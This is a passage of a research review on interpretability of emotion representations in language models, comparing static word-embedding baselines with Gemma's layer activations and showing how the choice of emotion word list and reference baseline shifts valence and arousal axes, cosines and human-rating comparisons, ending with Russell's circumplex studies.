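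Model-written stories might overstate the effect, because a model told to convey fear without naming it could rely on stock signs such as sweaty palms. Barenholtz therefore also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. On held-out comments, the average AUC was between 0.79 and 0.82. He then deleted every comment that contained any of 244 words, made up of the 27 labels, their synonyms in the WordNet dictionary and related forms. This removed about a quarter of the comments, and the AUC fell by about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81. The emotion words themselves clearly supplied little of the signal, although a dictionary list probably misses slang, so some fairly explicit emotional language may have remained.

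These results show how well the right emotion can be decoded from a text, but they provide little evidence about the circumplex. Twelve emotion vectors at right angles to one another could sort stories perfectly without having a valence axis, because no pair would be closer than any other. Barenholtz did not compare the layout of the twelve emotions with human ratings. He also did not run a language model on the 709 stories, so his emotion figures show how well fixed vectors do, but not how much better a model would do.

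### The circumplex from Gemma's embedding table

Hollowell's baseline fills part of that gap because it uses the same stories, 171 emotions and human ratings as his main study. He looked up every story token in Gemma 2 27B's embedding table, without running any of the model's 46 layers, and applied the same averaging, subtraction and cleaning to the embeddings. For the cleaning, he took the directions to remove from the embeddings of the neutral dialogues.

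| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance on PC1 | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Share of variance on PC2 | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of PC1 with human valence | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation of PC2 with human arousal | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

By squared correlation, PC1 of the embedding table accounts for 23% of the variation in valence ratings, compared with 52% for PC1 at layer 31. PC2 of the embedding table accounts for 3% of the variation in arousal ratings, compared with 45% for PC2 at layer 31.

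The variance shares are nearly the same in the table and at layer 31. PC2's share is slightly larger in the table, even though PC2 is almost unrelated to arousal there. Matching variance shares are therefore weak evidence that two maps have the same axes, and this includes the matching shares in Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two further measures cover the whole map instead of its leading axes. The pairwise similarities of the 171 emotions in the embedding table agree with those at layer 31 at an RSA score of 0.882. The square of that score is 0.78, so a linear fit to the table's similarities leaves roughly a fifth of the variation at layer 31 unexplained. K-means was also used to sort the emotions into ten families, and the families from the table agree with those from layer 31 at an adjusted Rand index of 0.481. Because k-means starts from random points, repeated runs on the layer 31 vectors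 also differ, agreeing with one another at 0.686 on average and 0.467 at worst. The table's families therefore match those at layer 31 about as well as the two least similar layer 31 runs match each other.

The correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 45 rated words. The valence correlation of 0.479 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.68, and the arousal correlation of 0.179 has one of −0.12 to 0.45. The embedding table contains some information about valence, but its correlation with arousal could be zero or moderate.

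### Six models and the cleaning step

Hollowell repeated the baseline on all six Gemma 2 models. After cleaning, PC1 of every embedding table correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51, and PC2 with arousal at 0.13 to 0.18. None of the six arousal correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero. The contrast between the axes also held when he replaced the 1977 ratings with two larger modern sets.

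Without cleaning, fixed word vectors reproduce more of the map for some models than for others. The table gives results for the base models. Each assistant-trained model is within 0.03 of its base model on every entry.

| Model | Valence, uncleaned | Valence, cleaned | Arousal, uncleaned | Arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.030 | 0.485 | 0.195 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.507 | 0.315 | 0.150 |
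| Gemma 2 27B | 0.378 | 0.479 | 0.282 | 0.179 |

In the two smaller models, the valence correlation of PC1 is close to zero until the cleaning step removes three directions, which hold half the variance of the neutral dialogues. Cleaning can cause such a jump without adding any valence, as a small example shows. Suppose the emotion vectors have two coordinates, with "joyful" at (4, 1), "calm" at (−4, 1), "angry" at (−4, −1) and "gloomy" at (4, −1). The second coordinate is valence. The first reflects something irrelevant, such as how many common function words the stories contain. The squared first coordinates sum to 64 and the squared second coordinates to 4, so PC1 follows the irrelevant coordinate, holds 94% of the variance and has a correlation of zero with valence. If neutral text also varies mainly along the first coordinate, cleaning deletes it, and the new PC1 is the valence coordinate.

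Hollowell similarly suggests that in the smaller models, the first component of the uncleaned vectors mostly reflects generic properties of tokens, probably including frequency and formatting, although he did not measure what the removed directions contain. This fits Hollis and Westbury's finding that word frequency and concreteness rank ahead of valence in a general vocabulary. Cleaning uses no emotion ratings, so it cannot add valence information from them, but for the 2B and 9B models, the claim that the embedding table has a valence axis refers to the cleaned table. In the 27B models the axis is visible before cleaning, possibly because the generic directions are weaker or because valence accounts for more of the table's variance. Model size could explain the difference, but so could training, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model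 from scratch.

For arousal, cleaning instead lowers the correlation in all six models. In the toy example, this would happen if the first coordinate separated "joyful" and "angry" from "calm" and "gloomy". Excited or furious scenes may well contain more exclamation marks and shorter sentences, so removing formatting would also remove some arousal. Hollowell did not test this explanation. Even without cleaning, the arousal correlations are at most 0.33, lower than those the same models reach two-thirds of the way through their layers.

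### Why valence and families come before arousal

An emotion family only requires that its members have similar vectors. One author wrote the "afraid" and "scared" stories about the same 100 premises under nearly the same instruction, so the two sets must have very similar vocabularies. Any table of fixed vectors, even a random one, would give identical vectors to two emotions with identical word frequencies.

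Hollowell has evidence that word frequencies alone can identify most emotions across different topics. He split the 100 topics in half, represented each emotion in each half only by the words in its stories, and looked for its nearest match in the other half. The nearest match was the correct emotion, out of 171, in 88% of cases, compared with 0.6% for guessing. Removing single-word emotion names from the texts made no difference. On the same split, maps he fitted between the activations of different Gemma models found the correct emotion in 87% to 92% of cases, about as often as word frequencies alone.

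A valence axis needs more than local similarity, because stories about joy must resemble stories about serenity or gratitude even where they share few words. Fixed word vectors capture this resemblance because pleasant words tend to appear in similar contexts. Averaging over many stories strengthens even a small signal in each word.

The studies by Westbury and Hollis and their colleagues suggest that fixed word vectors carry only a faint arousal signal, and if so, averaging can do little to strengthen it. Human raters disagree more about arousal than about valence, but this cannot explain the weak arousal result in Gemma's embedding table, because the same ratings of the same 45 words correlate with PC2 at 0.668 by layer 31.

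Hollowell suggests that valence is lexical and arousal situational, but says his tests cannot settle the question. The idea is plausible. "She sat by the phone and waited" could describe a peaceful afternoon or the hour before a diagnosis, and the reader may have to rely on a fact given several sentences earlier to tell which. An average of fixed word vectors includes that fact only as a few extra words, whereas a network can use it to change its activations for "sat" and "waited".

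But valence also gains a good deal from the layers. Hollowell's averages for groups of layers in Gemma 2 27B show where in the model this gain occurs.

| Stage | RSA agreement with layer 31 | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.882 | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| Layers 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| Layers 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| Layers 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
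| Layers 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| Layers 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.729 |

For the first 22 layers, valence is no stronger than in the embedding table. It then climbs steeply between layers 22 and 26, and arousal follows from layer 27. The arousal entries before layer 27 ignore the sign of the correlation, which flips from layer to layer, so even those low figures overstate how well the early layers capture arousal. Valence is thus already partly present in the word embeddings, but both axes gain much of their final strength in the middle of the network.

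The embedding table's correlation of 0.179 does not establish Hollowell's conclusion that the network "has to build arousal for itself", because it is the correlation of only one component. Arousal might lie on another component of the table or be spread over several. Something similar happens at layer 26, where PC2 alone has an absolute correlation with arousal of 0.41, but the best combination of PC2 and PC3 reaches 0.71. At layer 31 the figures are 0.67 and 0.75. PC2's correlation rises by 0.26 between these layers while the combination's rises by only 0.04, so most of PC2's gain comes from arousal moving onto it and little from new information about arousal.

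### Why a static baseline is a floor

Barenholtz calls his results a lower bound on what word associations can support. Any structure that fixed vectors reproduce was available without computing anything from context, but structure they miss might still come from richer word associations. A table with separate entries for each sense of a word, or for whole phrases, would still be static and would probably score higher.

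The bound is low partly because averaging ignores word order and gives little weight to a single word like "not". Adding "not" before "malignant" in a 100-word story moves the average only about a hundredth of the way toward the vector for "not". If a baseline missed half of an emotion map for these reasons, that would not show that the missing half involves a concept of emotion, because negation and grammatical roles would be enough to explain it.

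Both baselines depend on the stories as well as the vectors. Hollowell's embedding-table vector for "afraid" is built from the words of the "afraid" stories, not from Gemma's table entry for "afraid". The correlation of 0.479 with human valence therefore reflects the words Claude used for 171 emotions, as Gemma's table encodes them. Looking up the 171 emotion words directly could well give a different map. Barenholtz's comparison gives a rough idea of how much the stories matter, since directions built from them beat the label directions by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUC on stories that the same model wrote.

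A further weakness of Hollowell's baseline is that training adjusts Gemma's embedding table together with the model's layers. The table may therefore hold more emotional structure than co-occurrence alone would produce, because errors in later layers have shaped its entries, or less, because training need not store in the table what the layers can work out. Hollowell acknowledges that the pattern may be peculiar to Gemma's table and proposes repeating the test with the table of an unrelated model such as Kimi. The vectors Barenholtz used do not have this problem, but he tested them on twelve emotions and not on the circumplex. Running GloVe over all 171 sets of stories and comparing the components with human ratings would combine the strengths of the two designs.

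The result also depends on how many tokens' embeddings a researcher uses. Jingxiang Zhang and Lujia Zhong trained small classifiers to recognise emotions from a model's activations and found that they did no better than chance on the embedding table. Hollowell explains that they used only the last token of each text, while his baseline averages many tokens. If the last token is a full stop, its embedding is the same whatever the text says. Comparing one token's static vector with its activation would therefore credit the network with all the information the activation contains about the preceding words, including what a simple average of their embeddings could have captured.

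### What the model's lead can mean

The language models do better than fixed word vectors, which defenders of a richer interpretation can cite as evidence. On the same stories and ratings, Gemma's layer 31 beats its own embedding table on both valence and arousal, by a large margin on arousal. In all six models, the valence correlation rises by between 0.21 and 0.29 from the embedding table to the layer two-thirds of the way through, and the arousal correlation by between 0.24 and 0.49. Barenholtz also finds language models ahead of static vectors, sometimes far ahead, on the three other properties he studied (location, date of death and pain). Several things could produce this lead.

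The location test shows how much of such a gap a better static baseline can close. Barenholtz predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names and measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. Averaged word vectors learned from Wikipedia reached 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude, while Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, reached 0.89 and 0.90. Barenholtz then used vectors from the same Wikipedia system that each represent a particular place instead of the words in its name, so that two towns with the same name have different vectors. These vectors are still static, but they reached 0.79 on both coordinates, so more than half of the model's apparent lead came from information about which place a name refers to.

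Llama still had a substantial lead, with half of its predictions falling within about 760 km of the true location, against about 2,450 km for the place vectors. Barenholtz attributes most of the models' advantage to assigning places to the right country, because a predictor given only the country reaches an R² of 0.96 or more. All the methods ordered places poorly within countries, though Llama did best. The comparison favours the place vectors, which are given the correct identity of each place and come from the encyclopedia that supplied the list of places.

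Emotion words are similarly ambiguous. Separate vectors for "mad" meaning angry and "mad" meaning enthusiastic would probably improve a static emotion map, and some of what Gemma's layers contribute may be this kind of disambiguation. Because it depends on context, it counts as a contribution of the network, but it is still a more precise use of word associations and need not involve representing a character's state.

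A lead in principal components can arise even without using context. Suppose valence, some unrelated property and arousal have variances of 23, 14 and 5 in an embedding table, each on its own component. If a layer only doubled every token's arousal coordinate, arousal's variance would quadruple to 20, moving it from PC3 to PC2. PC2's correlation with human arousal ratings would rise from zero to a high value, although the emotions' order by arousal would not change. Gemma's layers certainly do more than this, but we cannot tell from a rise in one component's correlation whether they amplified an existing signal or created it.

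The valence axis raises the same question. PC1 tracks human valence ratings in both the embedding table and layer 31, but Hollowell did not measure whether it is the same direction in both. The layers might strengthen the table's direction, or they might develop a different one that agrees with the same ratings. He proposes measuring the angle between the two directions and the share of layer 31's emotion variance that lies along the table's direction. To learn whether layer 31's axis depends on the table's, a researcher would also have to alter the activations along the table's direction and see whether layer 31's axis changes.

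Barenholtz recommends that researchers report how far a model outperforms static vectors and whether it does so by making finer distinctions along dimensions that word associations already supply or by having structure they lack. By that standard, Gemma's lead on valence could well come from a finer version of what the embedding table contains. Its lead on arousal is more likely to reflect new structure, provided that arousal is not already in the table on another component. Barenholtz expects the strongest evidence about emotion in the model itself to come from experiments that intervene on the model and from scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost constant, because averaged word vectors barely change in such scenarios.

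## How the list of emotion words changes the axes

Principal components depend on which vectors a researcher includes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma, PC1 is the direction along which 171 chosen emotions differ most, and the emotions on another list could differ most along a different direction. Changing the list can rotate the axes and change how much variance each one explains, even though the model's activations for the "afraid" stories stay the same.

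### Four extra words

Suppose a model places eight emotions evenly around a circle of radius 1, with valence as the first coordinate and arousal as the second. "Happy" is at (1, 0), "astonished" at (0, 1), "sad" at (−1, 0) and "sleepy" at (0, −1). "Excited", "afraid", "bored" and "calm" lie halfway between neighbouring pairs, in that order. The squared coordinates sum to 4 on each axis, so the variance along each is one half. As in the earlier ring of words, the variance is the same along every line through the centre, so any of these lines could be PC1.

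Adding four words that the model places exactly where "sad" is, such as "unhappy", "miserable", "sorrowful" and "heartbroken", would bring the list to twelve words. Their squared valence coordinates sum to 8, but their average valence is −1/3, so subtracting the average removes 12 × 1/9, or 1.33. That leaves 6.67 for valence against 4 for arousal. PC1 is then a pure valence axis that explains 6.67/10.67, or 62.5%, of the variance.

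If the four extra words instead match "afraid", at (−0.71, 0.71), PC1 again explains 62.5% of the variance because the circle is symmetric, but it now runs diagonally from "afraid" to "calm". Across the twelve words, PC1 correlates with valence at 0.79, the square root of 0.625, and with arousal at −0.79. PC2 correlates with both at 0.61. The original eight words have the same positions in both cases.

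Readers can't tell from the variance share alone which word list produced it. Any other model that placed the eight words on the same circle would also give 62.5% for the same twelve words. Gemma's 26.7% and Claude's 27% come from the same list of 171 words, so the list probably explains some of their close agreement.

The words with human ratings may also differ from the words that set the axes. If only the original eight words had ratings, the diagonal PC1 would correlate with valence at 0.71 instead of 0.79. The same mismatch occurs when researchers fit the axes on 171 emotions and check them on 45.

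### Twenty-seven labels against 171

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues used a much shorter list, the 27 GoEmotions labels. For each label, they averaged the activations at the last token of every Reddit comment that carried only that label, then subtracted the average for neutral comments. They centred the 27 vectors, computed their principal components and compared these with valence and arousal ratings the model had generated for the labels. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PC1 correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

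Gemma's PC2 had correlated with arousal at 0.67, and Hollowell checked three possible reasons for the difference. The cleaning step was not responsible, because the correlation was still 0.62 with uncleaned vectors. The choice of ratings was not responsible either, because the correlation was 0.64 over 161 emotions with NRC-VAD, the lexicon of human ratings that Sun and colleagues had used.

Third, Hollowell checked the effect of list length by refitting the components on random sets of 27 of the 171 emotions. In two-thirds of the sets, arousal was no longer on PC2. The median correlation between PC2 and arousal was 0.43, and the middle half of the sets ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. He concluded that the size of the emotion set accounts for the apparent disagreement.

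The experiment shows that a short list is enough to make the arousal axis disappear from PC2, since the model, stories and ratings stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the GoEmotions study, which also differed in using Reddit comments, only the last token, and models trained as assistants. The study's 27 labels were not a random sample of the longer list, and they include "approval", "curiosity" and "realization", which many people would hesitate to call emotions.

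A month later, Hollowell fitted the components on only the 45 words that Russell and Mehrabian had rated, this time in six Gemma 2 models. As he had predicted, arousal was no longer on PC2. It moved to PC3 in all six models and correlated with that component at 0.67 to 0.77. The arousal direction was still present with the new list, but it ranked third instead of second.

He then resampled the 45 words 1,000 times, using the same draw for every model. In each model, arousal landed on PC2 in 25% to 36% of the draws. It missed PC2 in all six models in 59% of draws and landed there in all six in 22%, so the models agreed in about four draws out of five. If each model had an independent 30% chance of putting arousal on PC2, all six would have missed in only 12% of draws and succeeded in fewer than one in a thousand. The choice of words therefore mattered far more than the choice of model. However,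 the six models belong to one family and processed the same stories, so models from different developers might agree less.

Longer lists did not consistently put arousal on PC2. When Hollowell fitted the components on the 161 emotions that NRC-VAD covers, arousal was on PC2 in five of the six models. With the 126 emotions in another set of human ratings, by Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues, it was on PC2 in only two, the same number as with a subset of 42. That tripling the list from 42 to 126 did not change the count suggests that length is not the whole explanation. The lists of 126 and 161 emotions also contain different words and come with different ratings, and Hollowell notes that his comparison cannot separate composition from coverage.

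### Why arousal moves and valence stays

Some simple geometry explains why the list matters more for one axis than for the other. In the full set of vectors, positions on PC2 and PC3 are uncorrelated by construction. A subset of the words will usually have some correlation between them by chance, and principal component analysis removes it by turning both axes within their shared plane. If the two components have variances a and b and the new covariance is c, the angle of the turn, θ, satisfies

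tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

How far two axes turn depends on their covariance divided by the difference between their variances, so a small covariance can turn them a long way when the variances are nearly equal. In Gemma 2 27B, PC2 accounts for 13.4% of the variance and PC3 for 11.6%. In a random set of 27 words, the chance correlation between the coordinates on two such axes is typically around 0.18. The covariance is then 0.18 × √(13.4 × 11.6), or 2.2, and the axes turn by about 34 degrees. For PC1 and PC2, which account for 26.7% and 13.4%, the same correlation turns the axes by about 14 degrees.

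A turn of 14 degrees hardly matters for valence, because the cosine of 14 degrees is 0.97. Arousal is more affected, partly because it was never fully aligned with PC2. At the layer Hollowell used, the best combination of PC2 and PC3 correlates with arousal at 0.75 and PC2 alone at 0.67, which puts the arousal direction about 27 degrees from PC2. A turn of 34 degrees towards that direction would raise PC2's correlation to about 0.74, and the same turn away from it would lower the correlation to about 0.36. This calculation is rough, since a new set of words also changes the variances and mixes in other components. But the two values roughly span the range Hollowell found, so rotation could explain that range even if the model represents arousal just as clearly when the list is short.

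A component's rank is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has an arousal direction, because almost the same direction may rank second with one word list and third with another.

### Fitting an axis to the ratings

If arousal is spread over several components, a researcher can look for the combination that best matches the ratings. Sun and colleagues did this with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In Llama, the fitted axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Hollowell reports 0.89 for a similar fit to arousal in Gemma and treats the two results as matching.

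Such figures are hard to interpret unless the researcher tests the fitted axis on emotions that were not used to fit it. A regression with enough components can reproduce almost any 27 numbers. If ordinary regression used 10 components unrelated to arousal, it would explain 10/26 of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. With 20 unrelated components, the correlation would be about 0.88. The ridge penalty lowers these values by an amount that depends on its strength. Sun and colleagues do not state how many components they used or report predictions for left-out emotions, and Hollowell reports his 0.89 without a held-out test. Fitting the axis on 26 labels, predicting the 27th and repeating this for every label would test it with little computation.

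Some evidence suggests that 27 labels only loosely determine the arousal axis. Sun and colleagues refitted the axes to human ratings from NRC-VAD instead of the models' own ratings. The arousal correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.95 in Llama, from 0.79 to 0.83 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.81 to 0.87 in Qwen3-14B. They take this to mean that the models rate emotions in line with human annotators. The valence axes from the two fits had a cosine above 0.90 at every layer of all three models. For arousal, they report only that the cosine was above 0.65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees between two axes that both fit their ratings well.

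The spread of the ratings matters too. Sun and colleagues publish the values that Llama gave the 27 labels on scales from −1 to 1, and we can calculate from them how well a very crude axis would perform.

| Property of Llama's ratings of the 27 labels | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Labels below zero | 14 | 2 |
| Correlation of the ratings with a plain split into labels above and below zero | 0.98 | 0.79 |

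No label has a valence between −0.30 and 0.50, so the list splits into a pleasant group and an unpleasant group. An axis that distinguished only between these groups would correlate with the ratings at 0.98. A correlation of 0.89 or 0.97 therefore cannot show that the model orders emotions by degree of pleasantness.

Only "disappointment" and "sadness" have arousal ratings below zero, and "relief" is exactly at zero. Those two low labels account for 58% of the variance in arousal, and an axis that only separated them from the other 25 would correlate with the ratings at 0.79. Much of a reported correlation of 0.87 could therefore come from distinguishing two kinds of low mood from everything else. The valence ratings also have about three and a half times the variance of the arousal ratings, so principal component analysis has much less arousal variance to find in a list like this. The list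 also has no calm, pleasant states such as serenity, which would help separate arousal from valence.

Sun and colleagues tested the fitted axes on new material by projecting the model's representations of 44,728 single words onto them. The projections correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, accounting for about 50% and 5% of the variation. The drop in the arousal correlation from 0.87 to 0.23 cannot be attributed to overfitting alone, because the test also replaced whole comments with isolated words. Sun and colleagues argue that arousal depends on context that single words lack. In their steering experiments, pushing activations along the arousal axis made the generated text more agitated, which also supports the axis. Comments for a new list of emotions would test the axis without changing the kind of input.

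### More unpleasant words than pleasant ones

The list of 171 emotions has more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones. Hollowell counted 93 emotions on the negative half of Gemma's PC1 and 78 on the positive half, and asked whether the model or the list was responsible. For the 161 emotions that have an NRC-VAD valence rating, he regressed PC1 position on that rating and looked at the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted positions. If Gemma pushed emotions towards the unpleasant end, the residuals should lean towards that end too.

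The median residual was 0.05 standard deviations towards the pleasant end, and a test of whether the median differed from zero gave a p value of 0.99. Based on the ratings, 101 of the 161 emotions should have been on the negative half, but only 88 were. Hollowell concludes that the tilt towards negative emotions comes from the inherited word list, not from Gemma.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test can detect only uneven distortions, such as a model exaggerating mild displeasure while representing strong displeasure accurately. Regressions usually include an intercept, which forces the residuals to average zero. If Gemma shifted all 161 emotions equally towards the unpleasant end, the intercept would absorb the shift and the residuals would stay the same. The shift would not show up on PC1 in any case, because the analysis sets zero at the average of the list.

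Because zero is the average position of the emotions on the list, an emotion on the negative half is less pleasant than the list's average but not necessarily unpleasant. The 171 positions must average zero, so the 78 emotions on the pleasant half must lie, on average, 93/78, or about 1.19, times as far from zero as the 93 on the other half. Hollowell observes that the pleasant emotions are fewer but reach further.

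The same imbalance may affect the lengths of the emotion vectors. In Gemma, more pleasant emotions tend to have longer vectors, and the correlation between length and position on PC1 is 0.41. Hollowell interprets length as representational scale and warns against treating it as emotional intensity. But an emotion vector's length is its distance from the average of the list, and that average lies closer to the more numerous unpleasant emotions. In the twelve-word example with five words at the unpleasant pole, "happy" is 1.33 from the average and "sad" is 0.67, although the model placed them equally far from the centre of the circle. Measuring the lengths again from the average of a balanced list would show how much of the correlation remains.

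### What gets subtracted

An emotion vector is one emotion's average activation minus a reference. In Anthropic's method the reference is the average over all the emotions, so it also depends on the list. Sun and colleagues used the neutral comments as the reference instead. The choice of reference doesn't change the principal components, because subtracting the same reference from every emotion leaves the differences between emotions unchanged, and the analysis recentres the vectors anyway.

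Cosines do change when the reference point moves, because a cosine measures the angle between two arrows that start at that point. The four imaginary emotions from the first section had average activations of (8, 6) for "joyful", (8, 2) for "calm", (2, 6) for "angry" and (2, 2) for "gloomy". The table shows three cosines under three references. The second reference is the average after adding "delighted" and "serene", which have the same activations as "joyful" and "calm" respectively. The third is an invented neutral text with middling valence and very low arousal.

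| Reference subtracted | "Angry" and "gloomy" | "Joyful" and "calm" | "Joyful" and "angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four emotions, (5, 4) | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Average with two pleasant words added, (6, 4) | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Neutral text, (5, 0) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Adding two pleasant words to the list raises the cosine similarity between unpleasant emotions and lowers it between pleasant ones. Measured against neutral text, "joyful" and "angry" look similar because both emotions are agitated. Nearest-neighbour tables and the similarity tables used in RSA consist of such cosines, so they depend on the word list and the baseline even in a study whose principal components do not.

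The effect is larger for short lists. Adding one emotion to a list of n moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of the distance to the new emotion, which is 1/172 for the long list and 1/13 for the twelve labels that Barenholtz compared with one another. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses eight GoEmotions labels (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust), and each vector is one label's average minus the unweighted average of the other seven. In Llama's ratings, only "sadness" has low arousal, and it differs from the average of the other seven by 1.36 in arousal and 0.98 in valence. A direction built this way could respond to calm text nearly as readily as to sad text, although a model's activations may not match its ratings.

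Research on pain gives the clearest measured case. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open-weight models. Half of the 200 sentences in its main set describe five kinds of pain, from physical injury to humiliation. The other half are controls, which cover fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction is the average of the pain sentences minus the average of all five control categories, while the fear direction is the average of the fear sentences minus the average of the neutral ones. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.12, which would seem to show that the models represent pain and fear quite separately.

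When Tagliabue and colleagues measured the pain and fear directions from neutral sentences, the cosine between them rose to 0.58. The cosine between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. They explain that the control average includes the fear sentences, so subtracting it removes from the pain direction much of what pain and fear share.

A small calculation shows that this is enough to produce the numbers. Suppose that, measured from neutral text, pain, fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world each consist of one unit of shared unpleasantness and one unit of a component of its own, all at right angles to each other, and that the harmless sensations are the same as neutral text. The average of the five controls then contains 3/5 of a unit of unpleasantness and 1/5 of a unit of each control's own component. Subtracting this average leaves the pain direction with 2/5 of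 a unit of unpleasantness, its own full unit, and −1/5 of a unit of fear's own component. When the pain direction is compared with fear, the −1/5 offsets half of the 2/5, leaving an overlap of only 1/5.

| Reference subtracted | Pain and fear, calculated | Pain and fear, measured | Pain and negative emotion, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for pain, neutral for fear and negative emotion | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
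| Neutral for all | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Controls for all | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The measured values are averages over 25 models in the first row and 23 in the others. The calculation leaves out the cleaning step, and the close match is partly luck. But the calculation holds the imagined representations fixed, so the value can jump from 0.12 to 0.58 without any change in how a model represents pain. Barenholtz found the same dependence on the reference in averaged static word vectors, where a network's processing cannot be involved.

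The two cosines use different baselines, and neither is the right one. The pain direction measured from neutral text includes everything that distinguishes pain from plain facts, much of which is general unpleasantness. The direction measured from the controls keeps mainly what distinguishes pain from other bad things. Tagliabue and colleagues report both and conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion while keeping a distinct remainder. A study that reported only the first row of the table could have claimed a much sharper separation from the same activations.

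### What a study should report

The most informative addition would be to refit the components on many random subsets of the list, as Hollowell did with sets of 27, and report the distribution of correlations instead of a single figure. Recording only whether arousal lands on PC2 loses much of this information, because components that explain nearly equal variance can swap ranks between subsets. To check whether the direction itself is stable, a researcher can measure the angle between the full list's arousal direction and each subset's, or report arousal's best correlation with any of the first few components.

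If a list has few words for calm and pleasant states, random subsets of it will too. Reweighting can correct for uneven coverage if each region has some words. In the twelve-word example, giving each of the five words at the "sad" position a weight of 1/5 restores the even circle and the 50% shares. Real emotion words do not share exact positions, so the researcher would need outside ratings to decide which regions are crowded, and the choice of ratings would affect the axes.

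When the emotion words are spread evenly around the circle, it has no leading axis, so the answer to the usual question of whether valence ranks first depends on the word list as well as the model. A better-defined question is whether a direction fitted to valence or arousal on some emotions predicts the ratings of others on the same scale. For a supervised fit, this means reporting correlations on left-out emotions, the number of components, and the spread of the ratings on each scale.

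The 27 GoEmotions labels and the 171 emotions have not yet been compared on the same model, which would be the most direct test. Hollowell drew his sets of 27 from the 171, and Sun and colleagues used only the GoEmotions labels. A study could separate the effect of the list's length from the effect of its words by writing stories for the GoEmotions labels with the recipe used for the 171, then extracting both sets of vectors from Gemma. It should report cosines under at least two references, one from the emotions on the list and one from neutral text, because the pain results show how much the two can differ.

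## The human ratings used for comparison and their own word lists

Researchers check a model's emotion geometry against people's ratings of words. Psychologists chose those words, and their choice affected the human results much as the list of 171 emotions affects a model's axes.

### Russell's twenty-eight words

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, predicted that eight concepts would lie 45 degrees apart around a circle, in the order pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. To test this he used 28 words, which he describes only as a sample chosen to represent the domain of affect. They range from "happy" and "delighted" through "tense" and "afraid" to "droopy", "sleepy" and "serene". Eight of them are the adjectives for the eight predicted concepts, so no part of the circle could be empty.

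In the first task, 36 students at the University of British Columbia sorted the 28 words into the eight categories. They then placed the category names around a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other and similar feelings close together. Ten students produced the predicted order. Ignoring rotation and reflection, there are 2,520 ways to arrange eight names around a circle, so a student who guessed would almost never produce that order. Because the instructions told students to make a circle, the result supports the order of the categories but not the circular shape.

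In Russell's second task, which did not assume a circle, 34 other students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words by similarity into 4, 7, 10 and finally 13 groups. He then used multidimensional scaling, which places items that people judge similar close together on a map. The misfit, called stress, was 0.288 for a map with one dimension, 0.073 with two and 0.053 with three. Because a third dimension reduced the stress so little, he kept two, and the words again lay roughly in a circle.

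He made a third map by plotting each word's average ratings for pleasure and arousal. Each of the three maps accounted for 94% or 95% of the variance in each of the others.

Finally, Russell had 343 students rate how accurately each of 518 adjectives described their feelings so far that day. He analysed the ratings for the 28 words, using near-synonyms for two that were not among the 518. Two principal components explained 45.8% of the variance, and the next three added 13.1%. After rotation, the five-component solution looked less like a circle, with a happy–sad component, a tense–relaxed one, and separate components for sleepiness, anger and alarm. Russell kept the two-dimensional account because the five components were themselves correlated and formed a rough circle when he analysed them again.

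### The 1977 ratings

Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings, the benchmark for Claude and Gemma, cover pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). Each scale had six items, and people marked a position between two opposite adjectives on each item. At least 27 people rated each term. With 27 raters, the standard error of the average is about a fifth of the standard deviation of their ratings, so small differences between two words mean little.

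Russell took most of the ratings for his third map from the 1977 study and a 1978 follow-up. The 1977 ratings are therefore part of the evidence for the circumplex, so if a model matches them, a claim that it also reproduces the circumplex adds little independent support.

Hollowell suggests that PC3 is the natural candidate for dominance, but nobody has tested this in Gemma. Russell had set dominance aside by 1980, arguing that it concerned the causes or consequences of an emotion more than the emotion itself.

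### Which words belong on the circle

Other psychologists accepted a two-dimensional map but disagreed about the axes. According to *Dimensional Models*, a university textbook chapter, David Watson and Auke Tellegen objected in 1985 that Russell's axes did not pass through the densest clusters of points. They rotated the axes by 45 degrees and named them high positive affect and high negative affect. But each point is a word, so a researcher can make a region denser by adding synonyms. Russell had already argued that any rotation describes a circle equally well and that the different descriptions complement each other. This answers the objection only if the words are spread evenly around the circle, and those in the previous section's twelve-word example are not.

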